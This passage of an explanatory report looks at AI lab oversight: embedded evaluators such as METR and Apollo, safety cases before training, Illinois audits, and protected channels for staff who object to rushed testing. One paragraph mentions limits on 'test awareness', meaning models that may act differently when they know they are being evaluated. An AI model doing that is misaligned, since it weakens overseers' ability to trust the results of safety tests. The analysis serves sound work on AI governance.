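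Anthropic also hired Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group, and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which evaluators argued against significant commercial ties beyond such payment. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although developers let it use their models for free.

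Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in large banks. The access is similar, but Anthropic chose METR itself, whereas regulators appoint the bank inspectors.

There may also be too few evaluators. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. If so, embedding them could simply shift the shortage of time from the company's testers to the outsiders.

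### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to industries where failures can kill people. If a company requires a safety case before launch, running out of time should mean that it does not launch. In the example, the people who wanted to release the model would have to show that it was safe enough, rather than the testers having to prove it dangerous within 14 days.

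A safety case fits the error diagnosis because writing out the argument that a model is safe to release can expose a missing test. It also helps with trade-offs if someone with authority signs the case and accepts the remaining risk.

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers or actions. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, so less thorough documents could satisfy its proposal.

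The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use or release of the finished model. A company could follow them fully and still allow 14 days for final tests. They do protect against deadline pressure in one useful way, by asking developers to decide in advance how much test awareness in a model will block further progress. People who set such a limit months before a launch have less reason to set it too high.

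By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, though no outsider has confirmed its claim that the new requirements slow its releases.

A company can most easily evade the requirement by writing its safety argument to fit the launch date. Because the company also judges the argument and profits from the release, its staff may sincerely find weak evidence convincing. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows why someone outside the company should read the argument, preferably before the company acts on it.

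### Annual audits

Annual audits under Illinois law are due to start in 2028, so nobody yet knows what effect they will have. In written testimony on 12 May 2026, OpenAI endorsed state legislation for mandatory third-party safety audits. This was its first such endorsement, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026).

Audits work best on violations that a company could otherwise hide, especially routine ones and those committed for gain. They can help with situational violations if the auditor asks who set the schedule instead of just listing the tests that staff missed. They help less with trade-offs, because a company that breaks no rule may pass the audit.

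Audits against a company's own safety framework share the weakness of California's law, because the company can pass by promising little or by changing the promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a possible example from May 2025. In 2023, Anthropic had promised that by the time its models reached the third level of safeguards, it would define the fourth, including warning signs that a model needed it. It then released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards without defining those warning signs in detail. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and that its current policy defined the dangerous abilities that would require the fourth level.

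An auditor who checked only the current policy would probably have found no breach on this point. To catch such changes, an auditor would need to compare each launch with the rules in force when testing was planned and with the company's earlier practice. An annual audit may also come months after a rushed launch, so it is more useful for spotting patterns than for stopping a release.

### Protected channels for staff

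Testers are often the first to know that they have too little time. If they can't delay the launch themselves, a protected way to object gives them a chance to reach someone who can. METR wants stronger whistleblower protections partly so that the public can trust companies to follow their own policies. This remedy won't help if everyone inside the company mistakenly believes the tests are adequate, because nobody will know there is a problem to report.

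OpenAI told reporters it had internal channels for safety concerns, according to DT Next. But the two employees whose warnings it reportedly ignored in 2026 had already reached top executives. They needed a decision from someone who wasn't defending the release date. A company could require a written answer to every such warning before launch, and send copies to its board's safety committee and any embedded evaluators.

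A company can also undermine protection by giving a different reason for punishing staff. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October allege that it did this to them. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). Even if OpenAI is right that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, employees who can't tell what the rules allow may say nothing.

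Embedded evaluators will need those employees to talk. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing rumours, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation, though Apollo can still tell readers when that happens. Staff could talk more safely if they had a clear written list of what they may tell evaluators without permission, including how much testing time they had and whether they asked for more.
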